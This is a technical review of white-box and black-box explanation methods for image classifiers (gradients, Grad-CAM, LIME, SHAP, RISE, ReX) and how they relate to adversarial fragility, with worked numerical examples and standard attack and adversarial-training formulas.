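# White-box and black-box explanations of image classifiers, and what they reveal about adversarial fragility

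## Model access, attribution and adversarial fragility

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation, which changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, can often make the network give a wrong answer. Explanation methods estimate what in an image led the network to its answer. White-box methods use the network's gradients, activations or weights, while black-box methods only submit images and read the answers that come back. Since 2024, several research groups have used explanations to find what makes a classifier easy to fool, then retrained the classifier to rely on it less. It is unclear whether an explanation can identify the source of this weakness, especially when the method has no access to the network's insides.

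### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 benchmark, holds 3,072 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier as a function that takes N numbers and returns C scores, one per class. The raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

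The input gradient is the rate at which an output score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Suppose that an image has only three pixels, with brightness x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that a classifier scores it like this:

cat score = 4x₁ + x₃

dog score = 3x₂ + 1.2

The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores 2.6 for cat and 2.4 for dog, so the model labels it "cat". The gradient of the cat score is (4, 0, 1), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04, and brightening the third by the same amount raises it by 0.01. The gradient of cat's lead over dog is (4, −3, 1). Nielsen and colleagues point out that the gradient of a linear model like this one is its weights, which are the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from image to image and holds only for small changes to that image.

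An attribution map scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. The map can use the size of the gradient, which here gives (4, 0, 1) for "cat". It can also use how far the score falls when a pixel is blacked out, which is 2.0 for the first pixel and 0.6 for the third. Both maps rank the first pixel highest, but the two methods can disagree. In a darker image where x₁ is only 0.05, blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 0.2, less than the 0.6 for the third, although its gradient is still four times as large. Blacking out a pixel measures how much of the score it currently supplies, while the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, which is what an attacker exploits.

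### Levels of access

Engineers normally compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from a score through every layer of the network and so requires the network's weights. Someone outside the company that built the model may not have access to the weights.

| Level of access | What the holder gets | What it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | The name of the winning class | Checking whether an edited image changes the decision |
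| Class scores | A number for every class | Measuring how far an edit moves each score |
| Input gradients | The rate of change for all pixels at once | Gradient-based attribution maps, and attacks that follow the gradient |
| Activations and weights | The values inside the network and the parameters that produce them | Methods such as Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer |
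| Retraining | The power to change the parameters | Making the network rely less on a chosen feature |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation techniques along nearly the same scale. It puts output probabilities under "grey-box" access, a middle category for partial information. Writers on explanation, however, usually call a method black-box even if it reads the class scores.

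Access to a classifier's scores gives an outsider much more information than access to its label alone. With scores, an outsider can change one pixel value slightly, query the model again, and divide the change in the score by the change in the pixel value. Repeating this for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries to estimate one gradient, which the network's owner can compute in a single backward pass. This is why Casper and colleagues describe many query-based attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. The method fails with the label alone, because a tiny change to one pixel value almost never changes the winning class.

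The levels of access also do not always come in order. A company can let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any computation on a model but not copy its parameters.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) names a typical holder for each kind of access, though holders vary by case. The developer of a model has white-box access. A firm that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which includes logs and configuration but not weights. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more. That paper counts the training data as part of white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of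 evidence in AI auditing, notes that white-box auditors typically do not see the data. The disagreement matters little for explaining a single prediction, but retraining a classifier requires labelled images.

### Three meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" can describe a model, an explainer or an attacker, and the three vary independently.

Applied to a model, "black box" means that nobody understands how the model reaches its answers. *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024) uses the term this way for convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition. In this sense, a network is a black box even to an engineer who has all its weights.

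Applied to an explainer, "black-box" describes the method's access to the model. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) call an explanation method black-box if it works only through the model's interface. They classify LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, as black-box, and Grad-CAM as white-box.

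A black-box attacker can evaluate the classifier on chosen images but gets no gradient feedback. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) call such attacks "zero order" in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Zero-order attacks include transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares images against a different network and hopes that they also fool the target.

A single experiment can combine black-box and white-box approaches. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) call the networks black boxes because they are opaque, explain them with LIME, and then test the result against attackers with full access to the gradients.

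### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial perturbation. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. An adversarial perturbation δ is the change to x that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a budget ε and every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Researchers most often measure the size of δ with the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, under which ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

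Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. On the three-pixel image with ε = 0.03, FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, which gives (0.47, 0.43, 0.57). The cat score drops to 2.45, the dog score rises to 2.49, and the label changes. Changing a single pixel by up to 0.03 would not have changed the label, because cat led by 0.2 and even the most sensitive pixel shifts that lead by only 0.12.

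This adding-up is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial fragility. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. The limit on each pixel's change, ε, stays fixed as n grows, so thousands of negligible changes to a real image can add up to a large change in the score. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and their main evidence is that such a crude attack succeeds.

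Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead of one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size is α, and Π pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it works better on a network whose gradient changes from step to step. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points near each image and found that it kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-following attack would do much better, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

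They also gave adversarial training its standard form as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation of each image that maximizes the loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the loss low despite these perturbations. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then updates the network on the attacked versions.

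The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, meaning that it classified that share of unmodified test images correctly. Its adversarial accuracy, measured on attacked images, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% when the seven-step attacker had to prepare the images on an independently trained copy of the network. A defence can therefore look considerably stronger than it is if its designers test it only with FGSM, or only with attackers who lack access to its gradients. When the same group trained networks on FGSM images at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and showed no resistance to PGD, although FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD at smaller budgets.

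According to Modas, adversarial training requires heavy computation, often lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and protects mostly against the type of perturbation used in training. These drawbacks partly explain the appeal of methods that aim for robustness more selectively.

Papers state the budget on different scales, so their figures are easy to misread. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 8 levels is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ε = 8 that Mądry and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is therefore the same budget as the 0.031 in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing. The ε = 0.03 that Nayyem and colleagues use is slightly smaller, at about 7.7 levels, and ε = 0.01 is about 2.6 levels. Some older values do not convert as directly. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with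 ε = 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values no longer ran from 0 to 1.

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, limits ℓ∞ attacks to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 (about 0.016) on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. The leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares RobustBench models with ordinary ones. Models built for robustness still lose a good deal of accuracy under it. The ten CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART* range from 43.21% to 70.69% adversarial accuracy. On ImageNet, a robust transformer network in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) falls from 79.1% accuracy on clean images to 53.1% under AutoAttack.

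### Three meanings of "feature"

Papers on explanation and papers on robustness both look for the "features" behind a decision, but they often define features differently. Nielsen and colleagues treat each pixel as a feature, which suits a gradient. In LIME, a feature is usually a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels that the method switches on or off as one unit. In the theory of adversarial fragility, a feature is a pattern that may spread over the whole image.

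Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this last meaning exact. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled so that it averages zero with a variance of one across the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

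It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has done its worst to every image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this second quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack. A non-robust feature is useful because it predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop a network from learning combinations of features that an attacker can reverse.

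An invented example shows why the difference between a region and a pattern matters. Suppose every CIFAR-sized picture of a cat has a faint checkerboard that raises half of the 3,072 values by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, while pictures of dogs have the reverse pattern. A network could detect the checkerboard by adding up all the values with alternating signs. Leaving aside the rest of the picture, the total is about +31 for a cat. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 can turn each +0.01 into −0.021 and each −0.01 into +0.021, which moves the total to about −65, so the checkerboard is useful but thoroughly non-robust.

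Suppose a black-box explainer hides one patch of 8 by 8 pixels at a time. Each of the sixteen patches contributes a sixteenth of the total, so the attribution map is flat, although the checkerboard alone decides the label. A map of gradient sizes is also flat. The signs of the gradient, however, reproduce the checkerboard exactly, and FGSM uses those signs. Real features are less regular, and some are confined to one place. Even so, a map can correctly show how important each region is but still omit the pattern that an attacker exploits.

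### Spurious and non-robust features

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A non-robust feature is one that a small perturbation can reverse. Modas gives the example of a fish that a network labels "rabbit" because the fish appears on grass. Grass is spurious evidence for a rabbit, but it is robust, because changing pixel values by eight levels in 255 will not turn a visible lawn into water. The fine texture of an animal's fur may be the opposite case, a real property of the animal that a small perturbation can overwrite.

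*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are artefacts of the dataset from those that are entangled with robust features. The entangled features look meaningless on their own but are tied to something a person would recognise, so suppressing them to reduce fragility may also remove legitimate evidence.

There may also be no feature to find. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared the attacked network with copies trained the same way from different random starting points. Some perturbations that fooled the original left the copies' outputs almost unchanged. They call these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights, and found that they make up a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinarily trained networks at small perturbation budgets. Ilyas and colleagues had already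 allowed for such causes in a footnote. The method assumes that the copies rely on much the same features, which Crawford and colleagues concede will not hold for every architecture and dataset.

### The proposal under test

Nayyem and colleagues proposed a black-box method for reducing a network's reliance on spurious features in 2024, and Wang and colleagues developed it in 2026. The explainer LIME marks the features that a trained network relies on. The researchers flag some of these as spurious, retrain the network to rely on them less, and repeat. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a related method that constrains the network's explanations while training it on adversarial images.

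Wang and colleagues use "spurious" more broadly than usual. They flag a feature if it meets any one of three conditions: LIME gives it a high weight that a reference network does not support, its input gradient is large, or its LIME score varies a lot when the image changes slightly. The grass behind the fish might meet the first condition, and a fragile texture might meet the second. The gradient condition requires white-box access, so success with the full method would not by itself show that LIME had located the fragile features.

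In the three-pixel example, what contributes most to the current score differs from what an attacker can change to greatest effect, yet the proposal depends on a link between the two. An explanation may be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and still show only what contributes to the current score.

How much it matters that an explanation needs internal access depends on who is using it. A developer who can retrain a network directly already has its weights and can easily compute gradients, so a black-box explainer is useful only if it finds something the gradients miss. A customer who can fine-tune a model only through an interface does not have that access, nor does an auditor who can only send it images. *UNBOX* (2026) proposes analysing vision models from their outputs alone, on the grounds that most tools for exposing a model's spurious features need its internals,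 its training data or a probing dataset, and such outsiders may have none of these.

Auditing specialists disagree about how much these outsiders can achieve. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, warning that black-box explanations are often unreliable and may fail to identify which inputs actually cause an output. If queries can reveal the features behind adversarial fragility, a regulator could identify a model's weak points without the developer's help. Otherwise, a reassuring heat map from an outside audit is poor evidence that the model will withstand an attack, and the regulator will have to ask the developer for the gradients.

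## How the two families of explanation are computed

Most white-box methods measure how a classifier's score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, while most black-box methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The difference matters for fragility because an adversarial attack makes tiny changes to many pixels without hiding any part of the image.

### Gradient methods

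Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the input gradient to explain deep image classifiers. Their method runs the image through the network once, picks a class score S, and backpropagates it to the pixels. Each pixel then has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|

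A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.5, the largest of their absolute values. Computing the map requires one forward and one backward pass. According to Simonyan and colleagues, the pixels with large values need to change least to affect the score most, which is close to what an attacker wants to know. However, the map discards the signs and two of the three channels, and FGSM uses the sign of every derivative.

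Displaying the map can remove more information. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, a property that earlier work had used to generate adversarial examples. They capped these values at the 99th percentile because the rest of the map could otherwise look almost black.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed one pixel's derivatives while they gradually added noise too faint to see. The derivatives swung widely, although the network went on classifying the image correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

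M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each copy

*SmoothGrad* reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The results were judged by eye, and the paper leaves open whether the speckle in a raw map is an artefact or a true picture of how the network decides. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise is three to six times the usual attack budget of 0.031, so SmoothGrad may average away some of the rapid local variation that an attack exploits. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, which adds further noise to the map.

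Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. Nielsen and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone produces the output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, often all black, to the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + a(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ da

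With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. Programs approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass.

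On the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 2.0, 0 and 0.6 for "cat", the same values as blacking out each pixel in turn. Although the method uses gradients, it measures how much each pixel contributes to the score rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. It also assigns zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline it cannot highlight a black ball on a white background.

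Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to obtain a weight for that channel. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = average over (i, j) of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

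map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). With two channels weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations of 3 and 1 scores 1.3. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it requires access to activations and gradients inside the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used test network, the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so a white-box map can be coarser than a black-box one.

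### Occlusion and LIME

The simplest black-box method is occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early use of it. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used it as a baseline, moving a 64-by-64 square across a 224-by-224 image in steps of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 queries. Occlusion can miss duplicated evidence. If either eye is enough for the classifier to recognize a cat, covering one barely changes the score.

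LIME hides several regions at once. In the version of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels. LIME then greys out random sets of them, queries the classifier on each masked image, and fits a linear surrogate model g to the scores f:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error Σ π·(f − g)². The weight π = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as a masked image's distance D from the original increases, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels with non-zero coefficients, to ten in their image example.

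Suppose that the segmentation divides a photograph into a cat's face, its body and the grass behind it. Let D² be the number of hidden superpixels, and let σ² be 1.44, so that each hidden superpixel halves the weight. Five queries return these invented scores:

| Face | Body | Grass | Cat score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 | 1 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.20 | 1/2 |
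| visible | hidden | visible | 0.70 | 1/2 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.08 | 1/8 |

Four coefficients cannot match these five scores exactly, so the fit leaves an error in each row, equal to the score minus the fitted value. Call the error on the original image e. At the best fit, the weighted errors add up to zero over all five rows, and also over the rows in which any one superpixel is visible. For the face, which is visible in the first, third and fourth rows, this means:

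e + ½·(error with body hidden) + ½·(error with grass hidden) = 0

The body and the grass give matching equations, and the three equations together make the error in each middle row −e. The condition over all five rows is then e − 1.5e + (last error)/8 = 0, so the last error is 4e.

One more relation gives the value of e. In any linear model, twice the first fitted value, minus the next three, plus the last, is zero. The same sum over the actual scores is 1.80 − 1.70 + 0.08 = 0.18, and over the errors it is 2e + 3e + 4e = 9e. Hence e = 0.02. Subtracting the errors from the scores gives fitted values of 0.88, 0.22, 0.72, 0.82 and 0.00, and the differences between them give the coefficients:

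cat score ≈ 0.00 + 0.66·face + 0.16·body + 0.06·grass

LIME would colour the face strongly and the grass faintly. Nayyem and colleagues, who use LIME to guide training, keep only the absolute value of each coefficient, so evidence for the class looks the same as evidence against it.

The coefficients depend on the kernel width. With a very narrow kernel, the fully hidden image has almost no weight and the coefficients approach 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With equal weights, they are about 0.63, 0.13 and 0.03. The order stays the same, but the grass's coefficient falls by two thirds even though the classifier and its outputs have not changed.

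The fill colour can reverse the sign of a superpixel's coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying out the hidden superpixels, whereas *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as filling them with an average of neighbouring pixels. Suppose an average green replaces the grass, the score with only the grass hidden rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the other scores stay the same. The grass coefficient is then −0.01, which makes the grass weak evidence against a cat. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling hidden regions with synthesised image content because grey patches look unrealistic.

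Segmentation determines which regions LIME can distinguish. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, point out that superpixels follow edges and can therefore split an edge that the network uses as a single feature. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly change the superpixels. An adversarial perturbation is a kind of noise, so LIME maps of a clean image and its attacked copy could differ only because their segmentations differ. Using the same segmentation for both images avoids this.

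The number of samples matters because LIME tests only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. The generative-fill study uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples by default, but 50 superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ masks. Two runs can therefore give different coefficients, although Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples carry little weight.

More samples cannot help if the feature does not correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain. The same is true of the faint, easily reversed checkerboard in the previous section. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a linear surrogate may fail if the network is highly non-linear even near the image, though the size of the fitting error gives some indication of this.

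### RISE, SHAP and ReX

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does without superpixels. It switches the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask M dims some areas and leaves others visible. After N such queries, the importance of a pixel p is:

importance(p) ≈ Σ score(image × Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p) / (N · E[M])

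E[M] is the average value of the mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, a pixel's importance is the average score when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

RISE uses coarse masks for two reasons. Finer masks would need more samples, and masking pixels independently "may cause adversarial effects", because slight changes in pixel values can shift the score considerably. Coarse masks thus avoid the sensitivity that an attacker exploits. This makes the map more stable, but it also makes RISE poorly suited to finding fine-grained fragile patterns.

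SHAP divides the score among the superpixels by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Imagine revealing the superpixels of the cat photograph one at a time and crediting each with the change it brings. This takes three more scores: 0.64 with only the face visible, 0.20 with only the body and 0.10 with only the grass. If the face comes first, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.64 and the face earns 0.56. If it comes last, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and it earns 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, here 0.62 for the face, 0.15 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. These add up to 0.82, the difference between the original image and the fully hidden one. For M superpixels the formula is:

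φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i visible) − f(S visible) ]

With 50 superpixels there are far too many orders to try, so the sampling estimate averages over a random selection of them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. It fits a linear model to masked images as LIME does, but weights an image with k of its M superpixels visible by:

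π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k superpixels out of M. The weight is infinite for the original image and for the fully hidden one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier's output on both exactly. An image with one visible superpixel gets the same weight as an image with one hidden superpixel, whereas LIME gives less weight to heavily masked images. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the choice between the two kernels significantly changes the attributions.

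Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only explanations that add up the effects of the features and have three desirable properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes the masked scores as given, so the attributions still depend on how the image is segmented and how the masked segments are filled.

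SHAP methods differ in the access they need, so a study that reports only "SHAP" leaves its level of access unstated. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP in the same paper. Kernel SHAP is black-box, while Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers and needs access to the inside of the network. Deep SHAP takes a single backward pass per reference image, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025). A third version, GradientSHAP, integrates gradients.

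ReX looks for a small set of pixels that is enough, on its own, to keep the predicted label. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, base it on a formal theory of causation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when a fixed value replaces all the others. Finding the exact set is computationally intractable, so ReX approximates it:

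1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and queries the 14 combinations that hide at least one of them but not all.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that suffices alone scores 1, and each part of a smallest sufficient group of five scores 1/5.
3. It subdivides the responsible rectangles and repeats the test until they contain fewer than ten pixels.
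4. It averages the scores over 20 random starting divisions.
5. It restores pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

If the classifier returns "cat" whenever the score for "cat" exceeds 0.5, the face in the worked example is enough to produce that label without the other regions. ReX needs only the label to determine this, so it can be used with the lowest level of access.

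| Region | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP | RISE | ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 |

All five methods rank the face first, but their scores measure different things. Under RISE, a completely irrelevant region would score about 0.45, the average of all eight scores, so a RISE value is informative only when compared with other RISE values. ReX gives the body zero, even though hiding it lowers the classifier's score by 0.20, because the label doesn't change.

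Two properties of ReX matter for fragility. First, it assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues concede that this can fail "especially in the case of adversarial images", though they did not encounter this in practice. Second, restoring more pixels to a sufficient set can change its label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a set of pixels that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". Restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to "newt", although ResNet-50 labels the full photograph "ladybug".

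Chockler and colleagues also compared how many of each method's top-ranked pixels are needed to restore the label. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the average was 3.3% of the image for ReX, 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 10.3% for RISE. GradientSHAP needed 28.6%, Integrated Gradients 40.6% and Kernel SHAP 66.9%. On a vision transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers rather than convolutions, Grad-CAM's figure rose to 62.8%, against 16.9% for ReX and 22.5% for LIME. Every tool ran at its default settings, and the measure favours ReX, which is designed to search for small sufficient sets. A gradient map that spreads over the image scores poorly, even if the network's sensitivity is also spread out.

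### Access, cost and resolution

| Method | Access needed | Cost per image | Resolution of the map | Change probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Single pixels | Tiny |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 of each | Single pixels | Tiny, averaged over visibly noisy copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 1 of each per step on the path | Single pixels | Large: from the baseline to the image |
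| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at a convolutional layer | 1 forward and part of a backward pass | The layer's grid, 7 by 7 in ResNet-50 | Tiny, in activations rather than pixels |
| Deep SHAP | Weights and activations | 1 backward pass per reference image | Single pixels | Large: from the references to the image |
| Occlusion | Class scores | 441 queries in the set-up above | A 64-pixel square in steps of 8 | Large |
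| LIME | Class scores | 1,000 queries at the settings above | About 50 superpixels | Large |
| RISE | Class scores | 4,000 to 8,000 queries | Smooth map from 7-by-7 masks | Large |
| Kernel SHAP | Class scores | As many queries as the user allows | Usually superpixels | Large |
| ReX | Predicted label | 14 queries per split, over many splits and 20 starts | Patches of under 10 pixels | Large |

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries ReX makes grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. As a rough estimate, if every split quartered the area, a 224-by-224 image would need about seven rounds, so 20 starts would take about 2,000 queries. Kelly and Chockler found that a sufficient set averages 2,173 pixels, so restoring the pixels one by one would then take about 2,000 more queries.

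Computing time matters less than it once did to someone who runs the model locally. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. On a modern graphics card, Chockler and colleagues measured about 4 seconds for LIME or ReX and 10 for RISE, compared with about 3 for most gradient methods and almost no time for Grad-CAM. An outsider who must send each query to a company's server faces a greater obstacle, because the company may charge for queries or limit them.

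Authors draw the line between the two families in different places. Chockler and colleagues reserve "white-box" for methods with free access to the layers and call Integrated Gradients "grey-box", because a model may expose only its gradient. Cai and Wunder count both kinds as white-box and show that an explainer can estimate gradients from queries alone.

The last column of the table shows that all the black-box methods make large changes to a region, unlike an attacker. Some white-box methods consider only small changes, but Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP compare the image with a distant reference. A gradient map and a LIME map may therefore disagree because they test changes of different sizes, rather than because only one method has access to the model's internals.

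### The deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers score a map by using it to alter the image and measuring how the classifier's output changes. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues sets pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, records the class probability after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts in the map's favour. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

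In the worked example, deleting the face, then the body, then the grass lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.08. The area under this curve is 0.26 if the three steps are equal. The reverse order gives 0.64. Petsiuk and colleagues prefer such tests to comparing a map with boxes people have drawn around objects. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is correct but would fail a comparison with a box around the car.

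The reported deletion scores on ResNet-50 were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677 respectively. RISE did best on both tests, and neither showed an advantage for white-box access.

The main objection to masking is that masked images are unlike the classifier's training images. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that nearly every masked image ReX creates falls outside the training distribution. The score may then fall because the mask hides evidence or because the network responds to the mask itself. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may classify as a balloon.

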